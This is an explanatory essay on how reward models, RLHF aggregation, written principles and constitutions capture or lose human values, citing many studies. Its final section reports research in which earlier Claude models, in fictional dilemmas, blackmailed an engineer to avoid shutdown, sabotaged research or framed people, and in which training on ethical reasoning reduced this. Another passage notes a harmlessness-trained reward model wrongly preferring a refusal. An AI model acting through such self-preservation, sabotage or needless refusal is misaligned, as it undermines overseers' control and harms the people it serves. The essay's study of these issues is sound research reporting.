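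Nine models followed the value in only 30 per cent of more than 100,000 predictions. Guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent, so the models were systematically following the style. Individual models averaged between 23 and 40 per cent, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, because their reasoning often focused on the style.

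The models recognised the values. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, the models could match them accurately. But they failed to infer that a value, rather than a style, explained the user's choices. The feedback selected the wrong concept even though the model already had the right one.

Every question in this test sets a value such as justice or avoiding harm against a matter of style, so the part that gets lost is morally important by design. But the result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the value and the style predict the user's earlier choices equally well. The examples therefore don't show which one the user cares about, and either guess would be reasonable. People who checked the materials predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, which made their task easier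 than the models'.

All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the figure may not describe current systems. The test also gave the models examples to read rather than training them on preferences. The models followed some values more than others. For example, they followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism 42 per cent.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did better, whereas larger models did slightly worse on the Deep Value Benchmark. The difference probably comes from the data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, each new comparison gave the proxy more information about the gold scores. In the Deep Value Benchmark's examples, the preferred value always appears with the same style, so forty examples are no more help than five in determining which of the two was preferred. A larger model can't resolve that ambiguity,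 but a single comparison between one option with the value and another with the style could.

### When a group's name counts as a warning sign

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every possible single-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Some models gave words such as "homosexuals" and "blacks" scores close to the lowest in their vocabulary, alongside slurs or broken computer code. This is one of the more troubling findings about reward models, and a coincidence in real training data may explain it.

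They then compared the models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of entries taken from Wikipedia. There were about 7,500 entries in all:

| Entry | Rank given by people | Average rank given by models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

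Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is training meant to make assistants harmless. Abusive text often names the group it attacks, so group names appear disproportionately in the answers that raters reject. A reward model can then lower its prediction error by treating the name itself as a sign of abuse. This compresses the raters' preferences by ignoring the difference between mentioning a group and attacking it. The model is right about most of the abusive examples, but it penalises harmless and friendly answers that mention the same people.

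The suspicion is hard to confirm because developers document their training data poorly. EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample, and a single word gives a model no context for telling a respectful use from a hostile one. Christian and colleagues also did not test whether assistants trained on these reward models avoid the same words. If they do, the loss is morally serious, because people from the affected groups could find that an assistant avoids mentioning them.

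A learned model of preference can also lose one thing that matters by protecting another. *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a reward model trained for harmlessness scored a refusal highest because it treated a request about an email as a breach of privacy. People preferred the informative answer, and reward models whose training included helpfulness also scored it above the refusal. Giving harm more weight, as in the earlier example of the chat assistant, would not solve this problem, because the model's measure of harm is itself too crude.

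The models were also poor at telling bad things apart. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, their agreement with people was 0.19 for the hundred entries that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the hundred ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. Raters normally mark which answer is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suggest this may make reward models less sensitive at the low end of the ranking, where harmful answers belong.

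How much a reward model appears to have missed can depend heavily on the test. One of the ten models, ArmoRM, gives each answer 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, then combines them. According to *Do reward models encode what their labels claim?*, only one of the 19 scores predicted people's judgements better than chance on natural preference comparisons. On two more structured sets of evaluation data, 17 or 18 of them did. A designer who used only one kind of data would conclude that the model had kept nearly all of these values or lost nearly all of them, depending on which kind they used.

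## Whose preferences disappear when many people share one target?

Suppose 100 people share an assistant that must use one style of answer, A or B. Sixty of them slightly prefer A and would each gain 0.1 units of utility from it. The other forty strongly prefer B and would each gain a full unit. If the assistant is trained on a target built from majority choices, it will use A, which provides 6 units in total, although B would have provided 40.

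Counting choices reduces 100 people's preferences to a tally that omits how much each person cares. Aggregation loss is the best average utility that any shared target could give the group, divided by the average utility that the chosen target gives. Here it is 40/6, or about 6.7. A ratio of 1 means that no other shared target would have done better on average. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, call this ratio distortion; in rate-distortion theory, distortion instead means average error. Calculating the ratio requires assuming that one person's gain can be compared with another's, which choices alone cannot establish.

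### How many bits should each voter report?

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues treated the ballot as something to design and asked how the loss depends on the number of bits each voter reports. They assumed that each voter's values for the options add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by caring more about everything.

Letting people vote only for their favourite can lead to a very bad choice. Suppose 101 colleagues are choosing one of ten dishes for a party, and dish A wins with 11 votes to 10 for each of the others. A's voters barely distinguish the dishes, so each dish is worth about 0.1 to each of them. A is worth nothing to anyone else, so its total is 1.1. Dish B is worth 1 to each of its ten voters and almost 0.5 to each of the 80 who voted for the remaining dishes, so its total is about 51, or 46 times A's. A full ranking would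 have shown that B was the second choice of those 80 people.

With $m$ options, the worst-case losses grow as follows, ignoring constants and minor factors:

| Ballot | Bits per voter | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | $\log m$ | $m^2$ |
| Full ranking | $m \log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Rough values for the top options | $m \log\log m$ | constant |

When there are many options, rough values take fewer bits than a ranking and give a much better guarantee. A ranking uses bits to record the order of options that a voter hardly cares about.

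In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff settled how many bits each voter must provide to keep the loss at $d$ when there are $m$ options. It takes about $m/d$ bits if every voter answers the same fixed question, and about $m/d^3$ if the organisers draw the question at random but still ask everyone the same one. For 1,000 options and a loss of 10, that is roughly 100 bits per voter with a fixed question and one bit with a random one.

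*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) studies a different model of voting, in which people prefer options that are closer to them. It also finds that learning only whether a preference passes a single threshold of strength reduces the loss considerably, and that further thresholds add less and less. AI developers discard this kind of information when they reduce an eight-point rating to "chosen" and "rejected".

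There may be a reason to discard the strength of people's preferences. If strong preferences count for more, people gain by exaggerating. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove this incentive by recording only which option each person favours in each decision. That protects the result from exaggeration but also gives no extra weight to people who truly care more.

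### How badly can standard training serve the average user?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies aggregation loss in training from human feedback. In its model, each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and users choose between answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values. A number $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. If $\beta$ is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of cases, but picks an answer worth 0.1 over an answer worth 0 in only 62 per cent.

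This unreliability is useful because it shows how strongly people prefer an option. In the example with 100 people, if $\beta$ is 10, the sixty who slightly prefer A pick it 73 per cent of the time, while the forty almost always pick B. B then wins 56 per cent of comparisons. A wins only if $\beta$ is above about 16.

Noise doesn't reveal everything, however. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a loss below

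$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited users. For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. Their proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to 20 per cent of users and nothing to the rest, who value every other answer at 0.1. If $\beta$ is 5, the minority picks its favourite 99 per cent of the time and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. All the other comparisons are even too, so the data give no hint of which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others. With many answers to choose from, a method that has to guess will nearly always miss it, for a loss of about 2.5.

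Collecting several comparisons from each user could reveal the minority, because the same people would keep picking the same answer. But standard RLHF pools the comparisons without tracking who made them, and Gölz and colleagues show that the floor still applies.

If developers let the assistant move as far from the original model as they like, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about $\beta$ and at most the square of the floor:

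| $\beta$ | Floor for any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Developers normally limit this movement with a KL penalty, and then the worst case is far worse, growing exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose there are three possible answers and $\beta$ is 10:

| Answer | Worth to 9,998 people | Worth to 2 people |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 |
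| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 |

The original model almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps it that way, so the assistant must in effect choose between a and b. But nearly all the training comparisons involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, though b wins about 25 times in 100,000, mainly because of the two people, and a about 22. The reward model therefore scores b higher, and the assistant gives everyone an answer that is worthless to 9,998 of them. The loss is about 500. People who compared a and b directly would favour a by 73 per cent to 27, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the scores much.

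Gölz and colleagues also examined Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in the pooled comparisons. For the three friends choosing a restaurant, it would pick each place a third of the time. NLHF's worst-case loss equals the floor, with or without a KL limit. It still follows the majority when there are only two options, so it picks A if the 100 people choose reliably enough.

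### The reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme scores before the assistant trains on them. In a representative case, they found that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from minor factors. $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the original model gives it.

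The logarithm keeps $B$ small even when the mismatch is large. A thousandfold mismatch gives a $B$ of about 7, and a millionfold mismatch gives about 14. If there is no mismatch, the loss is at most a constant times $\beta$, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to that constant. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this result: both answers in every comparison come independently from the original model, $\beta$ is at least 1, and the reward model has unlimited data.

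The two results are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had left the matching case open. Together they suggest collecting comparisons on answers from the model that is about to be trained. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers is riskier. According to the summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF break down.

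That conclusion concerns average utility. Choosing B for the 100 people gives the best possible aggregation loss, 1, but leaves sixty of them with nothing.

### Why more detail doesn't settle disagreements

Work by Dong and colleagues on lumping and loops suggests that a richer description of each answer wouldn't let one score suit everyone. Suppose a reward model for the three friends classifies restaurants only as Mediterranean or not. It can't tell Italian from Greek, so it misses real preferences between them. A fuller description separates all three cuisines but exposes the loop, so the scores still come out equal. The avoidable training penalty is about 0.057 per comparison either way, and the extra detail only changes its source from lumping to disagreement.

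Dong and colleagues prove a general lower limit:

$$\text{avoidable error} \ge 2e + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2 P$$

$e$ is the average squared error in predicted choices caused by lumping answers together. $P$ is the chance that three random answers form a loop in which every majority exceeds a chosen size, with less weight on loops that contain a near-unanimous vote. $\ell$ is the score gap needed to match a majority of that size. For the friends' two-thirds majorities, it is $\ln 2$. A finer description lowers $e$ but raises the smallest possible value of $P$.

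*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns of the same loops in economic data, where researchers often have to treat a varied group as one representative person. Dong and colleagues cite a result that pooled preferences become almost certain to contain a loop as the number of annotators grows.

A more detailed description cannot make the best possible score worse on the same data, because a perfectly fitted score need not depend on the extra detail. The rise in total error that Dong and colleagues often measured at high levels of detail therefore presumably comes from how they fitted the scores. Their theorem does show that adding detail cannot remove all the error. They also show that training the description and the score together, while the assistant shifts towards high-scoring answers, need not find the best level of detail. The process can settle only once every answer the assistant still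 gives has the same score.

### Protecting people who lose out

The rules below divide utility very differently among the 100 people. Some rules produce sometimes A and sometimes B, so the figures are averages.

| Rule | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0.10 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximise the total | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's utility | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.1 |
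| Follow a randomly chosen person | 0.06 | 0.40 | 19.6 |
| Maximise the total, with at least 0.02 for everyone | 0.02 | 0.80 | 33.2 |
| Give each person their own preferred answer | 0.10 | 1 | 46 |

Chakraborty and colleagues, who argued that ordinary RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority, proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. The method, which aims for the third row, infers groups of annotators with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. The main objection is that this can greatly reduce the total benefit. The sixty people have little to gain from any answer, so they always risk being the worst-off group, and protecting them gives up more than three-quarters of the possible total.

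The result also depends on the measure of how badly off each group is. Brodkey and colleagues discuss a related method that minimises the largest training error among the groups. A group whose preferences are hard to predict can then dominate training, while another group with a smaller error remains far from the lowest error it could have had.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum is often a better compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and treat protecting the worst-off person as a special case. In the table, guaranteeing everyone 0.02 reduces the total by only 17 per cent. Following a randomly chosen person's preferences reduces it further, but nobody can gain by lying about what they want. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, because it can't be determined from the data.

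### A few shared dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that everyone judges answers on the same features but gives those features their own weights. With ten features, ten numbers describe a person's preferences, however many answers there are. The learner can then predict how that person would judge answers they have never seen. When one decision binds everybody, averaging people's weights loses nothing, because it gives exactly the average of their utilities.

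The losses occur before the weights are estimated. If a concern is missing from the shared list, nobody can give it any weight, even if it matters enormously to a few people. The weighted features are also added together, but some of the participants in Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation counted one feature only when another was present. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that a richer list can include such combinations, but each new entry gives the learner another weight to estimate for every person.

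Estimating how strongly people feel is even harder. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the learner infers this from how consistently they choose. A careful rater can therefore appear to care more than a hasty one whose feelings are just as strong, and so count for more in the average.

A coarser option is to give each cluster of similar people its own target. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, did this with people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts, and the models' win rates improved. Brodkey and colleagues' method uses groups that a developer names in advance, and one person can belong to several. It needs only one comparison per user. Its loss for a group approaches 1 if the group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows.

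### One target per person

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for full personalisation. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a shared model will be direct with everyone, though nothing prevents it from treating the two groups differently. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform others by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, and says the change helps minorities without making the majority worse off.

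Personalisation is plausible for tone and level of detail, but it fails when one person's answer affects somebody else. Two patients cannot both receive the same kidney, and a self-driving car cannot follow the separate wishes of everyone on the road. Personalisation also needs evidence about each user, and a typical person supplies few informative comparisons. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, of locking in people's current values and of psychological manipulation, and proposes universal safety limits within which models may adapt. Those limits are also a shared target, so when people disagree about them, some people's preferences can still be lost.

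### Are the losers predictably minorities?

Under these theorems, either the smaller or the larger group can lose. In the proof of the floor, a minority with intense preferences loses because its favourite answer looks no different from the others. In the example with a KL limit, the preferences of two people prevail over those of 9,998.

Brodkey and colleagues tested pooled learning on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, then checked the results on people whose ratings they had held back. Learning one shared mix of coffees raised average welfare, but it lowered welfare for several subgroups compared with serving the coffees in equal proportions:

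| Method | Average loss of the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Equal proportions, no learning | 1.12 |
| One mix learned with NLHF | 1.28 |
| Mixes adapted to groups | 1.08 |

The subgroups included people of a certain age, people with children and people who worked from home, so some were hardly minorities in the usual sense. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at the data. In a companion study, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing different kinds of reader. There, the shared mix reduced the worst group's loss from 1.74 to 1.36, partly because the readers largely agreed about two of the explanations, which were wrong and which few of them preferred.

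Who does the rating may matter more than how many people share a view. Gârbacea cites findings that models' opinions match those of liberal, educated Western people more closely than those of other groups. These people are a minority of the world's population but heavily represented among annotators. Gârbacea also cites research that found that models mispredict annotators in the minority even when they predict the majority well.

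Most people are in a minority about something. If 40 per cent of people hold the minority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6 per cent are in the majority on all ten. Losing occasionally may be acceptable when many people share a target. Losing is more serious when views are linked, so that the same people lose on formality, religion and politics.

A small group's preferences take more data to learn, whatever those preferences are. In the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove, the total number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy for a group is inversely proportional to its share of users. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about fifty times as many as one that makes up half, so even a method designed to serve both will usually learn the smaller group's preferences later.

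## Can human values be compressed into written principles?

A developer who already knows what a small group cares about can write it down instead of waiting for enough comparisons to reveal it. One sentence could protect a dietary law that hardly any users follow. Developers now train assistants on written principles as well as ratings, so an old question in moral philosophy has become practical: how much of what a good person knows can principles express?

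### The case against a moral code

McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules can fully express a person's view of how to behave. However carefully someone wrote the rules, they would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even if their view had not changed. He follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

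McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He replies with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's. McDowell argues that people agree 1002 comes next because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that even a stated rule depends on this shared sense.

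McDowell also doubts that a virtuous person weighs reasons against one another. He thinks that when courage calls for a rescue, the danger stops counting as a reason against it, rather than counting but being outweighed. A simple weighted sum cannot represent this, because it gives danger the same weight in every situation.

Jonathan Dancy has defended a more radical view, moral particularism, on which moral thought doesn't depend on principles. He argues mainly that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way, depending on who is present.

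One response is to add exceptions. One should keep a promise unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* objects that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. It also argues that even a complete list would only guarantee that a reason was present. For example, a person keeps a promise because they made it, and the absence of threats only allows the promise to count as a reason.

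For compressing values, the length of the clause listing a principle's exceptions matters more than whether every part of the clause is a reason. If ten exceptions work independently, ten short clauses cover them. But if the effect of each depends on all the others, a code may need a separate verdict for each of 1,024 combinations, and twenty such exceptions would produce more than a million. Dancy's argument doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. His critics point out that reasons could vary with context in ways a finite code could describe, and particularists reply that such a code would be a "cosmic accident".

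Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations can differ morally only if they also differ in some other way. A list of every possible situation and its moral verdict would therefore be accurate, but far too long to use. A designer can still ask how many errors a shorter set of principles would lead to and how serious they would be.

### A pattern that people can learn

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued against the particularists that right actions must share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely understand one another. Without such a pattern, the examples could not have taught them how to do this.

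The pattern can be complicated, since each new fact can reverse a judgement, though the reversals are not arbitrary. In one of their examples, someone learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. They judge it right when they learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when they learn that many more people died as a result.

The argument makes a persuasive case that moral judgement has some order, but a weaker case that the order lies in the actions themselves. On McDowell's account, a few examples are enough because teacher and pupil already find the same things similar. Tsu likewise concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that the argument doesn't refute the view that right actions share no descriptive pattern.

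Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct, a pattern can be learnable without being short. A standard result in learning theory makes this precise. Suppose a learner considers every rule that takes $L$ bits to write down, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all the examples so far. To be wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to see

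$$n = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random examples. For an error rate of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, a 10,000-bit rule, about 200 words of plain text, takes at most 69,000 examples. A million-bit rule, about 20,000 words, takes at most seven million. Both numbers are finite, so the fact that people learn from finitely many cases doesn't show that they learn anything brief.

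Children do not get seven million corrected moral examples. Either the rule they learn is much shorter than one that would require that many, or they start with strong expectations about which rules are likely and so need fewer examples. McDowell's shared sense of similarity could supply such expectations. If it does, a short message can teach a person a great deal but still be too little for a listener who lacks that sense, like the alien who had never heard of elephants.

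A designer would like to find a "surveyable" standard, which *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* defines as one of limited length and complexity. A neural network could classify moral cases reliably without following any surveyable standard. The simple model of people's Moral Machine choices was surveyable, but it missed the rule that humans come before animals.

### Simple rules for limited minds

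Moral philosophers had worked on limited capacity long before reward models existed. Consequentialists, who judge morality by its results, often distinguish standards, which explain why an action is right, from guides, which people can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing. "Buy low and sell high" describes success perfectly but doesn't help anyone choose a share, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" does.

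In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker argues that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the best expected results. Those results include the effort of teaching the code. A code with more rules, or more complicated ones, is harder to teach and easier to misapply, so a subtler code can have worse expected results than a simpler one.

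Suppose that teaching people to keep promises produces 100 units of benefit. An exception for emergencies would add 20, one for promises made under threat would add 8, and one for promises that no longer serve any purpose would add 3. If the effort of teaching each exception offsets 5 units of benefit, the best code includes only the first two. If it offsets only 2, the best code includes all three. Developers can train a model once and copy it, so the best code for machines might be longer than the best code for people, unless people also have to learn the machine's code to check that it is following it.

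On Hooker's theory, if the best code to teach says "keep your promises" with two exceptions, and neither covers pointless promises, then breaking a pointless promise is wrong, and the code is not mistaken for leaving out a third exception. Critics have long objected that this is rule worship, since it forbids some acts that would do more good. Hooker's code limits the harm this can cause by including a rule that requires people to prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules.

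R. M. Hare, by contrast, treated simple principles as approximations. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned and feel strongly about. At the critical level, they work out which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias that could think entirely at the critical level. People cannot, because they lack the time and information and easily persuade themselves that their own case is special.

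A value learner that used two levels would have to know when to switch between them. If it broke a rule whenever its estimate of true utility favoured doing so, it would be most likely to break rules where the estimate was too high. Suppose breaking a rule does good in one case out of 1,000, and the system detects every such case but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would then break the rule about eleven times in 1,000, and ten of those would be mistakes. Always following the rule would be a mistake only once, though that one mistake could be disastrous.

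### When the simplified version takes over

In Hare's scheme, people can still use their fuller values to correct the simple principles. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people can lose that check. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. For example, two friends of Nguyen's relative wore Fitbits on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

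Nguyen's main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Schools used to have different missions, such as doing legal research or serving a poor local community, and choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave up that mission.

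He uses an example from English history to explain why large institutions prefer such measures. Officials once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people with local knowledge could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can record and add up acres. But giving each family ten acres leaves some with far better land than others.

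Nguyen accepts some proxies. Someone can aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. He also grants that people may willingly choose value capture because a clear score motivates them, but they give up the chance to adjust the value to fit their own lives. As a rock climber, he was miserable pursuing ever harder climbs, the usual measure of progress, and much happier once he looked for elegant ones instead.

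Value capture could also hide the regret that a simplified target causes. If users of an assistant came to want what it was good at providing, their ratings would improve even if it never learned what they had originally wanted. Nguyen's evidence concerns institutional metrics, so it is unclear how often this happens with AI systems. Words may carry less of this risk than numbers, because people can interpret "a good education" in their own way but can't do the same with a school's rank.

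### Recovering principles from people's choices

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model compares answers according to a list of written principles, called a constitution, and its judgements replace some or all of the human feedback. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead start with people's choices and search for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones.

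The method shows a model each pair of answers with the person's choice and asks for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons. A principle can enter the constitution if it agrees with people's choices more often than it disagrees, and those with the largest margins enter first. Finally, a model uses the constitution to judge comparisons that weren't used to write it.

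Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people each judged. A model given the recovered constitution matched people's choices about as well as one asked only for the best answer. This was a weak test because the model already had similar preferences, so they also reversed all the human choices and looked for principles that would explain the reversed set. The last column of the table shows how often the model would have matched the reversed set by choosing the opposite of the answer it thought best.

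| Comparisons used to find the principles | Model's own preference | With recovered principles | Opposite of its own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

The principles led the model to choose against its own preferences, which is impressive for such a short list. But simply reversing the model's own choices would have worked better, so the list had lost some of what the model already knew about good answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so how much a written principle conveys depends on the model using it.

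The method is also designed to drop rare considerations. By default, it discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons, so that the constitution doesn't fill up with rules that fit only a few examples. The ranking also puts rare principles at a disadvantage. If a principle about dangerous doses applies to two comparisons in 100 and is right both times, it gains two points. A principle that favours longer answers might apply to all 100, be right in 55 and wrong in 45, and gain ten. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what drives most ratings, including biases such as a taste for length. A developer who trained an assistant on the result would need to add the principle about doses by hand.

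*C3AI* (2025) uses statistical analysis to reduce 58 human-written principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution to 15. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so a shorter list can still cover the same moral concern more than once.

A written summary can also describe one person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) have a language model turn examples of someone's ratings into a short description of their values, then measure how much the description helps another model predict their other ratings. Suppose the average prediction penalty is 1 bit with no information about the person, 0.8 with the original examples and 0.86 with the description. The examples reduce the penalty by 0.2 bits and the description reduces it by 0.14, so the description keeps 70 per cent of the usable information. Sorensen and colleagues found that their profiles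 kept more than 70 per cent and were more informative than demographic details. People can also read and correct their own profiles, which they could not do with a list of network weights.

### One principle or many?

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested a far more extreme compression by training models on a constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as gaining power. Longer constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model with the general principle was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback.

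As plain text, "good for humanity" takes 136 bits, too few to spell out a moral outlook. The principle works by pointing to a concept the model has already learned. The drawback, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, is that the model fills in the meaning from its training data. If some views of humanity's good are more common in that data than others, the model may adopt them, and this bias may be hard to notice before people start using the model.

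A specific principle leaves less to the model's judgment than a general one. Two models with different ideas of the good would reach the same answer if both followed "Do not reveal a patient's diagnosis to their employer." But that principle covers only one kind of case, and someone has to think of that case in advance. General principles can cover cases that nobody foresaw, though nobody can be sure how the model will handle them.

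### Fixed rules for a few cases

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's earlier constitution was basically a list of individual principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead describes two ways to guide a model, by clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good judgement. It uses both but relies mainly on judgement, so most of the document explains what the model, Claude, should weigh and why. It keeps fixed rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, for a few kinds of high-stakes behaviour. For example, Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

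Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but objects that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a checklist, and argues that a model will apply a principle better in new situations if it understands the reasons for it.

A fixed rule can still be better than case-by-case judgement when the stakes are high. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with a technique that could be used to make a biological weapon, and ten of them are attackers. A rule that refuses everyone turns away 9,990 legitimate researchers. A model that judges each request and is wrong 1 per cent of the time turns away about 100, but it also helps 0.1 attackers on average. The rule is better if helping one attacker is more than about 99,000 times as bad as refusing one researcher.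 That is plausible for a weapon that could kill millions of people, but not for most requests that assistants receive. Attackers can also keep rewording a request until the model misjudges it, which strengthens the case for the rule.

Hard constraints protect values that reverse water-filling drops because they rarely affect the data, even though they matter enormously when they do. The constraints work only for dangers that someone has identified. A company also chooses them, and its constitution doesn't have to summarise what people in general want. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the document for its detailed definitions, examples and ranked priorities. He also notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and the businesses that build on Claude.

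### Training on reasons

McDowell observed that people learn to judge from a few cases, together with "some surrounding talk" about why each response is right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how much such explanations add when the pupil is a language model. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

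| Training examples | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI acts well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

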